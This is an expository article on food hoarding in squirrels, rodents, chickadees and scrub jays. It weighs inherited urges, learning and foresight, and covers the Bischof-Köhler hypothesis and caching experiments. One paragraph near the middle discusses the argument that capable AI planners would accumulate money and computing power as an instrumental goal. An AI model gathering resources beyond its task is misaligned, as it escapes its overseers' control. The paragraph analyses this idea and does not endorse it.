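# Food Storing by Instinct and by Foresight in Squirrels, Scrub Jays, Great Apes and Trained AI Agents

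## Three ways an animal can come to store food

Many mammals and birds, including squirrels, hamsters, jays and nutcrackers, store food for later use, which is called hoarding or caching. Larder hoarders keep one large store and defend it, while scatter hoarders spread their food over many small hiding places. Tree squirrels include both sorts. *Flying squirrels, hidden treasures* (Chow, 2023) notes that American red squirrels mostly keep their nuts and seeds in one spot, while Eastern grey squirrels hide them one at a time in tree cavities, between logs or in holes in the ground.

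*Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity* (Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues, 2014) describes how the fox squirrel, also a scatter hoarder, buries a nut. The squirrel turns the nut in its paws and mouth, and may flick its head rapidly with the nut between its teeth, probably to judge its weight and soundness. It often carries the nut away from other squirrels before digging, and sometimes abandons the hole and digs another. It then tamps the nut into the soil with its front teeth and covers it with leaves and loose earth. In October food is plentiful, because the nut trees have only just passed the peak of their crop. The squirrel will want the nut in winter or spring, so what makes it bury the nut in October?

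The squirrel may have inherited an urge to bury nuts that the season and the nut trigger. It doesn't need to know what the nut is for. Plenty of behaviour that looks like preparation works this way. Some German populations of the blackcap, a small warbler, migrate southwest towards Africa, and others fly west to Britain. When researchers bred captive birds from each group, the young took their parents' direction wherever they had grown up. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson (2006), in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, cite this as behaviour that seems to look ahead but involves no planning.

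A squirrel may also store food because it has learned from past recoveries. Digging up and eating a nut last February may have made it readier to bury nuts now. But reward ordinarily strengthens an action the animal has just performed, and a squirrel waits months between burying a nut and eating it. Clayton and colleagues think simple delayed reward is unlikely to explain food storing even in their own experiments with jays, where the delays were hours or days. They allow that finding the food might remind the animal of hiding it, so that the reward strengthens the remembered action.

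The third way is foresight, in which the squirrel buries the nut because it expects food to be short in winter. According to Clayton and colleagues, either the animal has a purpose in mind when it caches, or the apparent purpose is an "illusionary teleology", meaning that natural selection or reward has made purposeless behaviour look purposeful.

These three ways can combine. A squirrel could inherit the urge to bury food and learn which lawns are safe to bury it in, without using any foresight. So asking how much each contributes to a particular act is usually more sensible than looking for a single explanation.

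### Why the behaviour evolved and what runs it now

Squirrels bury nuts presumably because ancestors with stores survived lean months better and left more young. Biologists call this an ultimate explanation, because it gives the evolved function of the behaviour. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that makes a particular squirrel dig at a particular moment. Knowing one explanation does not tell us the other. A squirrel that only feels an urge to dig and a squirrel that imagines the coming winter might bury the same nut in the same place, and natural selection would favour them equally.

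An animal that fattens in autumn also stores food for winter, as body fat, and nobody thinks it is planning ahead. In *The evolution of foresight*, the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) ask whether hoarding is fundamentally different from putting on blubber, and answer "Perhaps not."

Selection can produce an animal that plans, so "selection or foresight" is a poor way to frame the choice. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) propose that human foresight evolved because imagining future events lets an animal act flexibly in situations its ancestors never met, which improves its chances of survival. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) argues similarly that memory is valuable to an animal for what it does for the future, and hardly at all for how accurately it records the past. Conversely, once a useful behaviour is common, selection may favour a less demanding and more reliable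 way to produce it, so that descendants do by instinct what their ancestors had to work out or learn.

Natural selection helps explain all three ways of storing food, because the capacity to learn also evolved. The three differ in mechanism. The term "inherited hoarding" is best reserved for any storing that develops without the animal having learned that stored food is useful later.

### Learning, planning and foresight

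Model-free learning, a term used in psychology and computer science, strengthens or weakens actions according to their past results, without predicting the outcome at the moment of choice. Established habits are an everyday example. Clayton and colleagues repeat the psychologist William James's example of a man who went up to his bedroom to change for dinner and found that he had put on his nightgown and got into bed.

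Model-based planning means choosing an action by predicting its consequences from a learned picture of how the world works. A driver who hears that a bridge is closed, for example, takes another road without first driving to the bridge and finding it blocked.

Episodic foresight is narrower than planning in general, though the two are hard to tell apart from outside. It means imagining a specific future situation and acting now to prepare for it, as when someone pictures next week's job interview and rehearses answers to the likely questions. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) contrast knowing that the sun will set with picturing a sunset. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, makes the corresponding distinction for the past, noting that a rat may know that pressing a lever brings food without remembering ever having pressed it. Similarly, a squirrel might plan without episodic foresight,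 burying nuts because it knows that food is scarce in winter but not picturing any winter morning.

### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans act for a future need that they do not feel now. For example, a person may buy tomorrow's dinner just after eating, but a lion with a full belly does not hunt zebras.

Suddendorf and Corballis (1997), in *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind*, named the hypothesis after Wolfgang Köhler, Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler. Köhler had watched the chimpanzee Sultan work out how to reach bananas, which took some thinking ahead. But Sultan was hungry at the time, and Köhler regarded such anticipation as belonging to the present. Bischof and Bischof-Köhler turned the observation into a general limit on animals. Suddendorf and Corballis (1997) linked it to what they saw as a wider inability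 to hold in mind a state that conflicts with the current one. They admitted that nobody had clearly defined "need" or "drive". The evidence was also thin and mostly anecdotal. In a survey of 73 primatologists, comparative psychologists and ape-language researchers, five sent observations they thought might count against the hypothesis, but none described a clear case.

Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) concede that hoarding "superficially" contradicts the hypothesis, since a well-fed squirrel that buries a nut is providing for a hunger it does not have. They then narrow the claim to flexible behaviour that is not instinctive. This is reasonable, but it means that whenever a hoarding species does well in a test with stored food, a sceptic can attribute the success to instincts peculiar to hoarding. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) nonetheless counts experiments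 with two species of jay as clear evidence against the hypothesis, while noting that critics dispute work of this kind and that some of it has failed to replicate.

### The spoon test

Endel Tulving, the psychologist who distinguished memory for personal episodes from memory for facts, proposed a test of foresight in 2005, based on an Estonian children's story. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (2014), a review of later versions of the test, quotes the story. A girl dreams of a birthday party with chocolate pudding, her favourite, but she cannot eat any because guests had to bring their own spoons and she has none. The next night she goes to bed with a spoon in her hand.

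To pass a version of the spoon test, an animal must obtain a tool in one place to meet a later need in another. Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, add that no current cue or need may prompt the animal to do so. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* describes a version for children. Three- and four-year-olds learned to open a box of stickers with a key of a certain shape, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the key for a broken one. After 15 minutes of games in another room, the children could choose one of four keys to take back. The right key was chosen by 65 per cent of the four-year-olds and 29 per cent of the three-year-olds, who did no better than guessing.

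The condition about needs is easy to overlook. An ape that saves a tool for getting grapes may want grapes the whole time, in which case it has prepared for another time and place but not for a different need. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) raised this objection to early experiments with apes. An animal could pass a loose version of the spoon test without contradicting the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

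### Two senses of "fixed"

People often call instincts fixed, which can mean inherited or inflexible, and a behaviour can be one without the other. An inherited behaviour develops without the experiences that might have taught it. In the 1870s Douglas Spalding kept young swallows in boxes too small for them to stretch their wings, and they flew soon after he let them out. Kohn (2024), in a history of the dispute over instinct, credits him with the method of isolating young animals to separate instinctive from acquired behaviour. An inflexible behaviour runs the same way whatever the circumstances.

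Many of the movements a fox squirrel uses to bury a nut appear to be inborn, but the effort it puts into storing one varies. Delgado and colleagues gave ten wild squirrels on the University of California's Berkeley campus a series of 15 nuts, one at a time, in summer, and did the same with 13 others in autumn. The squirrels spent about 42 seconds on each cache in summer, when food was scarce, and 21 seconds in autumn. They travelled for about 34 seconds with a hazelnut and 17 with a peanut, which is more perishable. None of this requires foresight, since an inherited urge to store food can vary with the season and the type of nut. According to *Caching for where and what* (2017), squirrels vary their caching least in autumn, so it will seem rather mechanical to anyone who watches only then.

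James's story about the nightgown describes the reverse case, in which a person's acquired habit had become inflexible. So whether a behavior is flexible or rigid is only weak evidence of whether it is planned or inherited.

### Observations that tell the answers apart

Five kinds of observation work better. One is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a reward worthless and checks whether the animal stops working for the reward before it has a chance to relearn by trial and error.

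| Observation | Inherited urge | Learning from past recoveries | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A naive animal, which has never recovered a store or lived through a winter | Stores food | Does not store | Has little to foresee from |
| First trial of a new problem | Fails, unless the problem resembles one its ancestors faced | Does no better than chance | Can succeed |
| Outcome devaluation | Goes on storing, unless the urge itself depends on appetite | Goes on until bad recoveries weaken the habit | Cuts back at once |
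| Action against a present appetite | Possible | Possible, if the action has paid before | Possible |
| Use of a new means | Not expected | Only after reward | Can succeed |

Each has a limitation. With naive animals, the experimenter has to specify which experiences they lack. Daniel Lehrman, a critic of the idea of instinct whose work Kohn recounts, pointed out in 1953 that isolation removes only some experiences. A squirrel raised alone in a cage has still handled food and moved about. For hoarding, the most important experience is benefiting later from stored food, and an experimenter can withhold that fairly cleanly.

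Suddendorf and Corballis argued in 2010 that only single trials can show foresight, because over repeated trials an animal may learn an association or fall back on a general rule. In these studies, children had one trial each and apes had 14 to 17. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* calls the single-trial requirement unrealistic because nobody can explain to an ape what is about to happen. It adds that learning by association should make apes perform worse over the trials, since picking up the tool brings no immediate reward. The complaint about fairness seems right, but a fifteenth success is still less informative than an early one. Researchers who report results trial by trial let readers judge for themselves.

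In the classic devaluation experiment, summarised by Clayton and colleagues, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet and gave them another type free. They then taught each rat an aversion to one of the two types, with no lever available. Finally, they brought back the lever but supplied no pellets. Rats with an aversion to the pellets they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free ones. Without pellets during the test, the rats could not have been learning from new results, and must have used what they already knew about the lever. This is good evidence that they were predicting an outcome rather than acting from habit. However, they were predicting only a few seconds ahead, and the experiment cannot show whether a rat imagines anything.

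Evidence that an animal acts against its present appetite bears most directly on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but it is ambiguous on its own, as the well-fed squirrel shows. It becomes persuasive when the animal also uses a new means. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007) recommend setting problems that require behaviour not typical of the species, then varying the need (such as hunger, thirst or warmth), the place and the interval. An inherited urge to bury nuts, for example, will not help a squirrel secure water for a thirst it does not yet have.

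### Why AI researchers take an interest

Some AI researchers argue that any capable planner will gather resources such as money and computing power, whatever its final goal, because they help with almost any aim. Resources would then be an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps to get something else. Unrelated species of animals hoard food, but this is good evidence for the argument only if they do so by planning. If squirrels bury nuts out of an inherited urge, their hoards are evidence that selection favours storing food where winters are lean, but not much evidence of what planners would do. The same doubt applies to a learned agent, an AI system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. It may collect resources because collecting brought reward in training, or because it predicts that they will be useful. These two causes would lead to different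 behaviour once the resources stopped being useful.

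## Rearing, hormone and field studies of inherited hoarding

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised European red squirrels with no chance to learn about storing food. He kept them away from other squirrels in bare wire cages, where they had nothing to dig in, and fed them only liquid food. Their food never ran short, so they had never benefited from a store. When he first gave them nuts, they ate until they were full, then carried more nuts away and tried to bury them.

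The squirrels went through the same motions on a bare floor. A squirrel would search the room with a nut in its mouth, choose a spot, often in a corner or against something upright, and scratch at the floor. It set the nut down, pushed at it with its snout as if ramming it into a hole, and swept its forepaws over it as if covering it with earth. It then left the nut lying in plain view.

This is a very clear case of inherited hoarding. The squirrels made the movements in the right order on their first attempt, so they had not learned the sequence by trial and error. They also completed it without hiding anything, which suggests that each step triggers the next with little check on the result. Although an empty room limits what a squirrel can do, one that was trying to hide a nut would presumably have tried again elsewhere or pushed it under something. These squirrels also had no experience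 of winter or buried nuts, so they had very little to base a plan on.

Lehrman's objection, that isolation removes only some of an animal's experience, applies here too. Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, gives what seems to be the right answer in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965). The experimenter has to remove only the experiences that could carry the information in question. Lorenz's example is the male stickleback, which attacks rivals when it sees their red bellies. The fish needs oxygen, light and small crustaceans to grow up normally, but it could not learn from any of these that a rival is red underneath. Likewise, a squirrel may learn to use its paws by climbing about a cage, but it cannot learn there that nuts keep well underground.

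Some inherited behaviour does need practice unrelated to its purpose. *The Evolution of Animal Behavior*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, gives the example of the laboratory rat. A mother rat builds a nest even if she grew up alone, but not if she grew up in a cage with nothing to carry in her mouth. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels evidently did not need even that much practice.

Other captive rodents also store food they don't need. Jacobs and Liman (1991), in *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, mention that their eight hand-raised squirrels often cached nuts and hamster chow in their cages. Brandt's voles, which live on the grasslands of Inner Mongolia, hoard in autumn for a long winter. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation Are Associated with Activation*, studied voles from a laboratory colony founded in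 1999. These voles had lived at a steady 23 degrees, with 16 hours of light a day and as much food as they wanted. When the researchers connected each vole's cage by a tube to a second cage containing food, 14 of the 20 carried food home, and the other six hoarded little or nothing. The urge to hoard therefore varies between individuals, and selection can act on that variation if some of it is heritable.

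### Burying and opening nuts develop differently

Squirrels learn their technique for opening nuts through practice, although it looks as uniform as their inherited way of burying them. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1956), in *Über die ontogenetische Entwicklung der Technik des Nüsseöffnens vom Eichhörnchen*, followed 21 captive squirrels, some of them for years. They gnawed their first hazelnuts all over, at random, until the shell wore thin somewhere and broke. With practice they wasted less effort, and 20 of the 21 eventually arrived at the same efficient technique. The squirrel gnaws a groove up one broad side of the nut to the tip and a matching groove on the other side, sets its lower front teeth in a groove like a crowbar, and splits the shell in two. One male opened his first nut at 60 days old, was concentrating on the broad sides and the tip by his fourteenth nut at 76 days, and had mastered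 the technique by his thirty-ninth at 94 days. The one squirrel that never adopted it was a slight female, who may have lacked the strength.

Eibl-Eibesfeldt concluded that only the separate movements of nut-opening are innate: turning the nut in the paws, gnawing it and prying with the teeth. Squirrels pry even when they have placed their grooves so badly that the nut cannot split. They have to learn to combine these movements. Four squirrels that he gave no hazelnuts until adulthood began by gnawing holes, and took three or four weeks to reach the splitting technique. They all reached it because hazelnuts are alike, so the easiest way in is the same for every squirrel. The shell is easier to gnaw along the grain than across it, and a shallow seam on the broad side gives the teeth a good hold.

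So the fact that all members of a species do something the same way is poor evidence that they inherit it. The evidence that squirrels inherit burying is better, because naive squirrels bury their first nuts with all the movements in order. Opening and burying nuts should also develop differently because a squirrel opening a nut finds out within minutes whether its method works and can improve it on the next nut, while a squirrel burying a nut doesn't find out for months. If a young squirrel had to learn that stores are useful by going hungry in winter, it might not survive until the next autumn.

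Squirrels also have to learn which nuts are worth having. At first, Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels took an interest in any object up to the size of a walnut that they could pick up and turn. They gnawed wooden cubes, cardboard nuts and glass nuts, and rejected empty or wormy hazelnuts only after bad experiences with them. Later they could recognise a bad nut by sniffing it briefly and turning it in their paws. But even experienced squirrels found glass nuts irresistible, and tame ones regularly stole ornaments from the Christmas tree and hid them in the usual way. This suggests that the feel of a smooth, round object can trigger hiding even in an animal that has had ample opportunity to learn that such objects are inedible, although the observation is informal and the squirrels may have mistaken the glass balls for food.

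### Hunger, hormones and day length

Researchers have traced the control of inherited hoarding furthest in the Siberian hamster, a small rodent that carries food back to its burrow. Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider (2013) review this work in *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior*, separating appetitive behaviour, which brings an animal into contact with food, from consummatory behaviour, which is chewing and swallowing. After a fast, rats and mice usually eat more. Siberian hamsters hoard far more but eat little or no more than usual, so experimenters can use them to study the drive to get food separately from the drive to eat it.

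Fasting raises a hamster's blood level of ghrelin, a hormone that comes mainly from the stomach. In a study published in 2005, Erin Keen-Rhinehart and Timothy Bartness injected ghrelin into hamsters that had not gone short of food. A dose that raised ghrelin to about the level of a 48-hour fast made the hamsters eat a little more and hoard much more, and the increase in hoarding lasted for days.

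Ghrelin acts on the brain, partly through cells in the arcuate nucleus, a small region of the hypothalamus. Many of these cells make neuropeptide Y (NPY) and agouti-related protein (AgRP), two signalling molecules that stimulate appetite. Diane Day and Bartness reported in 2004 that AgRP injected into the brain increased hoarding more than eating. In 2007, Keen-Rhinehart and Bartness showed that Y1, an NPY receptor, contributes to the extra hoarding after a fast or a dose of ghrelin. Unlike ghrelin, leptin, a hormone from body fat, inhibits the appetite-stimulating cells. As an animal loses fat, its leptin level falls and this inhibition weakens.

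However, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which destroying the arcuate nucleus did not prevent the rise in foraging and hoarding after a fast, so other parts of the brain must be able to produce this rise. Their own experiment with voles suggests two candidates. Voles that had just hoarded showed more activity in dopamine cells, which are involved in motivation and reward, and in cells that make orexin, a molecule linked to arousal and appetite. This is a correlation, and these cells were also more active in voles that had just eaten.

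How the voles responded to a 48-hour fast depended on whether they could hoard. Voles with food in the cage and no opportunity to hoard ate 33 per cent more than unfasted voles in the first two hours. Voles with the tube and the second cage hoarded 140 per cent more than unfasted ones in the same time, but ate no more. Each group had only seven animals, the researchers had excluded the six non-hoarders, and they reported that the difference in hoarding only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. But the finding fits the hamster results well.

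Hoarding of this kind is consistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A hamster gathers food because of its body's present state, even though the store will feed it later. Squirrels, by contrast, tend to store when they are full. Jacobs and Liman had to feed their squirrels shelled hazelnuts for about 23 minutes before the squirrels would bury anything. Hunger therefore doesn't trigger all hoarding, but fullness is also a present state, and natural selection could have tied the urge to hoard to either one.

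Hoarding can be under hormonal control and still involve foresight. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues note that people bring home more groceries the longer it has been since their last meal, yet people can also plan. The injections show that a bodily signal is enough to increase hoarding, but they leave open whether an expectation can also make a hamster hoard. The case against foresight in hamsters rests more on parsimony, because a plan isn't needed to explain behaviour that a hormone already accounts for.

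Day length can also trigger hoarding. Chickadees, small North American birds of the tit family, hide seeds and insects one at a time, mostly in autumn. In 2003, Scott MacDougall-Shackleton, David Sherry and colleagues reported that captive black-capped chickadees stored more food under short days than under long ones. Natural selection could favor a response to day length because it is a reliable cue. Days shorten before every winter, while mild weather can precede a severe winter and food can remain plentiful until the first snow. The experiment alone does not prove that the response is inherited, since a chickadee that had already lived through a winter could conceivably have learned what short days lead to. Some animals also hoard without this cue, as Zhang and colleagues' voles did under a constant 16-hour day.

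### When selection favours storing

An animal that stores food gives up a meal, spends energy and may never recover the food. An inherited urge to store can spread only if the animals that have it leave more young, on average, than those that lack it.

Suppose that eating a nut is worth 1 unit of survival and reproduction to a squirrel in October and 5 units in January. The squirrel has a 30 per cent chance of recovering a nut it buries, and the energy and exposure to predators involved in burying it reduce its value by 0.2. A buried nut is then worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.2 = 1.3 on average, compared with 1 for a nut eaten at once. Selection therefore favours burying, even though the squirrel loses seven nuts out of ten and need not know any of these figures. Burying breaks even when the chance of recovery is 24 per cent. If harder winters raise the value of a January nut to 10, the break-even chance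 falls to 12 per cent.

This calculation leaves out the other squirrels. Malte Andersson and John Krebs argued in *On the Evolution of Hoarding Behaviour* (1978) that hoarding can spread only if the hoarder is more likely to recover its food than its neighbours are.

To see why, suppose that ten unrelated squirrels share a wood. Squirrels again find 30 per cent of the buried nuts, but now they are all equally likely to find any given nut, so each squirrel, including the one that buried it, has a 3 per cent chance of getting it. If all ten bury a nut, each can expect 10 × 0.03 × 5 = 1.5 from the ten nuts. Subtracting 0.2 for the effort of burying leaves 1.3, which is more than the 1 each would have got by eating its nut in October. But a squirrel that eats its own nut and searches for the other nine gets 1 in October and 1.35 in winter, or 2.35 in total. Such squirrels leave more young than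 the hoarders, and their descendants take over the wood until no squirrel buries nuts. Hoarding could not start there either, because a single hoarder among nine eaters would give up the 1 from eating its nut and lose another 0.2 burying it, for an expected return of 0.15.

The condition is easy to write down. Let *p* be the hoarder's chance of recovering a nut it buried and *q* the chance that any particular neighbour gets it. Let *V* be the value of the nut in winter, *E* its value if eaten at once, and *C* the cost of burying it. The hoarder comes out ahead of a neighbour that does not hoard only if

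(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *E* + *C*.

If *p* and *q* are equal, the left side is zero, and storing cannot spread however valuable food is in winter. With the numbers above, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than 24 percentage points. If a squirrel has a 30 per cent chance of recovering its nut, for example, storing can spread only if each neighbour's chance is below 6 per cent. The condition is weaker among relatives, because a nut eaten by a daughter still partly benefits the mother's genes.

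Larder hoarders gain their advantage by guarding their stores. Robin and Jacobs (2022), in *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels*, describe how the North American red squirrel piles cones in a midden, a heap of discarded cone scales that stays cold and wet and so preserves the seeds from one year to the next. The squirrel defends the territory around the midden, and a mother sometimes gives up her territory and its store to a daughter. Scatter hoarders cannot guard hundreds of separate nuts, but they can remember where the nuts are. Jacobs and Liman set out to test this when most biologists assumed that squirrels found buried nuts by smell.

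The researchers let each of their eight grey squirrels bury ten hazelnuts in an outdoor enclosure of about 4.6 by 9.8 metres, then dug the nuts up. After 2, 4 or 12 days, they buried new nuts in the squirrel's ten sites and in ten sites that other squirrels had chosen. The person burying them did not know whose sites were whose. In the area that a squirrel searched after two days, its own sites outnumbered the others by 1.3 to 1 on average, but it took nuts from its own sites and the others in a ratio of 2.7 to 1. After 4 or 12 days, the two ratios were 1.6 to 1 and 2.3 to 1. The squirrels favoured their own sites even when a nut at another squirrel's site was closer. Since they had never touched the new nuts, they could not have identified their own sites by the nuts' smell.

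The squirrels therefore had the kind of advantage that Andersson and Krebs's condition requires, though not a very large one. Allowing for what was available, they took their own nuts about twice as readily as others' after two days, and about 1.4 times as readily after the longer delays. In the example above, a twofold advantage is enough only if the hoarder recovers nearly half its nuts. The small enclosure probably understates the value of memory, because a squirrel there is never more than a few metres from any nut, whereas in a wood a squirrel without memory would first have to find the right patch of ground. But the experiment may also overstate the value of memory, because it stopped at 12 days and wild squirrels have to remember for months.

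Smell still matters, since every squirrel in the experiment also found at least one nut in another's site. Robin and Jacobs report that wild yellow pine chipmunks steal more from competitors when the air is humid, because humidity makes buried seeds easier to smell. So the neighbours' chance, *q*, varies with the weather.

### Do better hoarders live longer?

To test whether selection favours storing in the wild, field biologists need to follow known animals for most of their lives. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* (1995) reports one such study. Squirrels that recovered many buried tree seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season than squirrels that recovered few. Those that spent more time recovering hoards also lived longer, and females among them tended to wean more young over their lifetimes. The time a female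 spent recovering food had no significant effect on whether she produced a spring litter.

These associations may not be causal, because a strong, healthy squirrel with a good territory may both dig up more nuts and live longer. The study also measured how much squirrels recovered, which depends on memory, luck and the neighbours as well as on how much they stored. Adding nuts to some squirrels' stores and removing them from others' could separate these possibilities.

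Something a little closer to that experiment happens among North American red squirrels when an older male dies. According to Robin and Jacobs, older males have larger middens, and a squirrel that takes over a dead male's midden breeds earlier and leaves more young. The newcomer did not gather that store, so its own hoarding ability cannot explain its success, although the squirrels that win the best middens may be stronger to begin with. A young squirrel also has a better chance of establishing itself if it gets a territory before the autumn cones ripen.

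Researchers have looked for selection on memory in chickadees. Benjamin Sonnenberg, Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues fitted wild mountain chickadees in the Sierra Nevada with electronic tags and hung groups of feeders that read the tags. Each bird could get food from only one feeder in the group, and the researchers counted how many wrong feeders it visited before going to the right one. They reported in 2019 that young birds that made fewer mistakes were more likely to survive their first winter. In 2022 Carrie Branch and colleagues linked performance on this task to genetic differences among the birds. If memory is partly heritable and birds with better memories survive more often, the average memory of the population should improve.

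The feeder task tests the ability to find caches only indirectly. Jacobs and Liman had pointed out long before that remembering a food source is probably easier than remembering caches, since a hoarder has many more places to remember and only one chance to learn each of them. A good memory could also help a chickadee in ways unrelated to storing food. Still, the result is what we would expect from Andersson and Krebs's condition. Once a species depends on scattered stores, a better memory widens the gap between *p* and *q*, which makes the urge to store more advantageous.

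### How flexible is an inherited hoarder?

Field experiments on fox and grey squirrels suggest how much an inherited urge can vary with circumstances. Delgado and colleagues found that fox squirrels spend longer on each cache when food is scarce and carry hazelnuts further than peanuts. *Mechanisms of Cache Decision Making in Fox Squirrels (Sciurus niger)* (Preston and Jacobs, 2009) examines the squirrel's earlier decision whether to eat the nut or bury it.

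Researchers offered squirrels on the Berkeley campus one nut at a time. Six squirrels that received nuts without shells buried 29 per cent of the peanuts, 60 per cent of the hazelnuts and 83 per cent of the almonds. In a second experiment, 15 squirrels buried 29 per cent of peanuts without shells but 51 per cent of those in the shell. For hazelnuts, they buried 36 per cent without shells and 63 per cent in the shell. Burying nuts in the shell makes sense because they last longer in the ground and take longer to eat. The squirrels also dug more trial holes when other squirrels were near.

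Squirrels were more likely to flick their heads before burying a nut than before eating one. In the first experiment, they did so with 58 per cent of the nuts they buried and 27 per cent of those they ate. Turning the nut in the paws had no such connection with burying. Eibl-Eibesfeldt had seen hand-raised red squirrels turn their very first nut this way at two and a half months old, so the movement seems to need no practice.

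Fox squirrels may also sort their nuts. In *Caching for where and what*, Delgado and Jacobs gave 45 wild squirrels 16 nuts each, four of each of four kinds. According to Scientific American, some squirrels received four almonds in a row, then four of another kind and so on, while others never received the same kind twice in a row. People followed the squirrels and recorded where they buried each nut. Squirrels that collected all their nuts from one place tended to bury each kind in its own area, even when the kinds came in mixed order, but squirrels that collected from several places did not. Sorting might help squirrels remember their nuts, as grouping the vegetables together helps people remember a shopping list, but the experiment did not measure whether squirrels that sorted their nuts recovered more of them.

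A squirrel buries the nuts that will keep, takes more trouble over the better ones and arranges them so that it can find them again. Each of these behaviours can follow from a rule that refers only to the present, so none of them proves that the squirrel is planning. A squirrel could inherit a tendency to bury whatever is hard and heavy, to walk further with a heavier nut, and to dig again if it sees another squirrel.

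Inherited behaviour can be quite flexible, even in insects. *The Evolution of Animal Behavior* describes burying beetles, which bury small dead animals and lay their eggs on them. If an experimenter ties a dead mole to the ground, the beetles cut the ties. If a dead mouse lies on a brick under a thin layer of sand, they dig in vain for a few hours, then drag it around until it comes off the brick, and bury it there. They keep working towards the same result by different means, and in this respect they are more flexible than the squirrel that made the movements of covering a nut when there was no earth. Yet hardly anyone would say that the beetles picture their larvae.

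Litter size, like autumn fat, can suit future conditions. Robin and Jacobs report that female North American red squirrels have larger litters ahead of a heavy cone crop, when there will be food for more young. The squirrels must be responding to some sign of the coming crop, but no one thinks they choose how many embryos to carry.

There is some direct evidence that squirrels follow rules rather than calculate when they bury food. Grey squirrels tend to bury their favourite foods in the open, where hawks are more of a danger but thieves less of one, and the foods they like less under trees. Researchers in England examined how wild grey squirrels made this choice and found that they relied on established rules of thumb and took little notice of cues to the danger at that moment. A squirrel that weighed the risks by predicting the outcome of each burial should have paid attention to those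 cues. The rules may be inherited or learned.

Learning also accounts for some of the flexibility. A captive Siberian chipmunk that keeps losing food from its larder switches to scattering it. This requires only that the losses weaken its tendency to use a larder and leave its tendency to scatter food intact. A squirrel that returns to a nut it buried 12 days ago knows something about the past, but it may have buried the nut without any thought of coming back, so memory for caches does not settle whether storing involves foresight.

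Robin and Jacobs describe captive grey squirrels that preferred to store kinds of seed they had not yet stored, which gave them a more varied supply. This is perhaps the most suggestive finding, since a person stocking a larder for winter would do the same. But a squirrel that has just buried several acorns may temporarily lose interest in acorns, and would then store a balanced diet without intending to.

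## Memory experiments: what jays know about their caches

A squirrel may wait three months before it digs up a nut, so it is hard to study how one recovery affects what the animal stores next. The western scrub jay, a member of the crow family, will bury food in a tray of sand in the morning and search for it the same afternoon. Clayton and colleagues note that scrub jays in California's Central Valley store insects as well as nuts, and that temperatures there range from below 10 degrees to over 40, so buried insects spoil much faster at some times than at others. A jay that remembered only where it had buried its food would dig up many rotten insects.

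### Worms that rot and peanuts that keep

In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment on whether jays remember what they buried and when, as well as where. They gave each hand-raised bird an ice-cube tray filled with sand and surrounded by a distinctive wall of toy bricks. A clear cover blocked one half, and the bird had 15 minutes to bury one kind of food in the other. After 120 hours it buried another kind in the half that had been covered, and four hours later it could search both halves.

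The jays buried peanuts and wax worms, which are moth larvae that they prefer to peanuts when fresh. The worms had been buried for 124 hours when a bird searched for them if it had buried them first, and for four hours if it had buried them second. One group of birds had already learned, over several rounds with other trays, that worms are good after four hours and rotten after 124. For the final test, the researchers removed all the food and put in fresh sand so that the birds couldn't use smell or disturbed sand to find it.

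Four of the five birds in this group went first to the worm side when the worms would have been four hours old, but all five went first to the peanut side when the worms would have been 124 hours old. They could not have been judging by how familiar the tray looked, because they had last seen it four hours earlier in both cases.

Perhaps the jays had forgotten the older worms. To check, Clayton and Dickinson trained a second group in the same way but always swapped the old worms for fresh ones before the birds searched. These jays went first to the worm side after both delays, so they could still remember after five days where they had put their worms. With a third group, the researchers took the worms away on the long trials, as a thief might. The switch to peanuts was weaker in this group. After the long delay, 29 per cent of the birds tried the peanut side first, and the group as a whole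 had no clear preference.

Clayton and Dickinson called this episodic-like memory, meaning memory of what happened, where and when. It can be identified from behaviour, without assuming that the jays consciously recollect the event.

A recent attempt to repeat the result, *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025), was less clear. Suddendorf and Corballis had suggested that a jay's memory for its favourite food might start strong and then fade. With only two places to search, a bird that had forgotten where its worms were would often search the nuts anyway, so the new experiment added two trays in which the birds had buried nothing. Only four of the 11 jays completed it. After four hours, all four went first to the worm tray, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. After 76 hours, one went first to the pine nuts, one to the worms and two to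 the empty trays. Over the full 20 minutes, the birds searched the pine-nut tray most after the long delay, but the difference was not significant. The repeat is therefore decent evidence that jays lose interest in old worms, but weak evidence that they then turn to the nuts. Four birds are too few to overturn the original, which had the group with fresh worms to rule out forgetting.

### Learning about decay after burying the food

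Clayton, Yu and Dickinson then tested whether jays could apply new information to caches they had already made. Their birds had learned that crickets are fresh after one day and rotten after four. At new delays in between, the jays still searched for crickets. In another test, reported in 2003, the birds buried crickets and peanuts in one tray, then learned from another tray that crickets rot within three days. When they got the first tray back, they searched for the peanuts instead of the crickets. They still searched for crickets they had buried recently.

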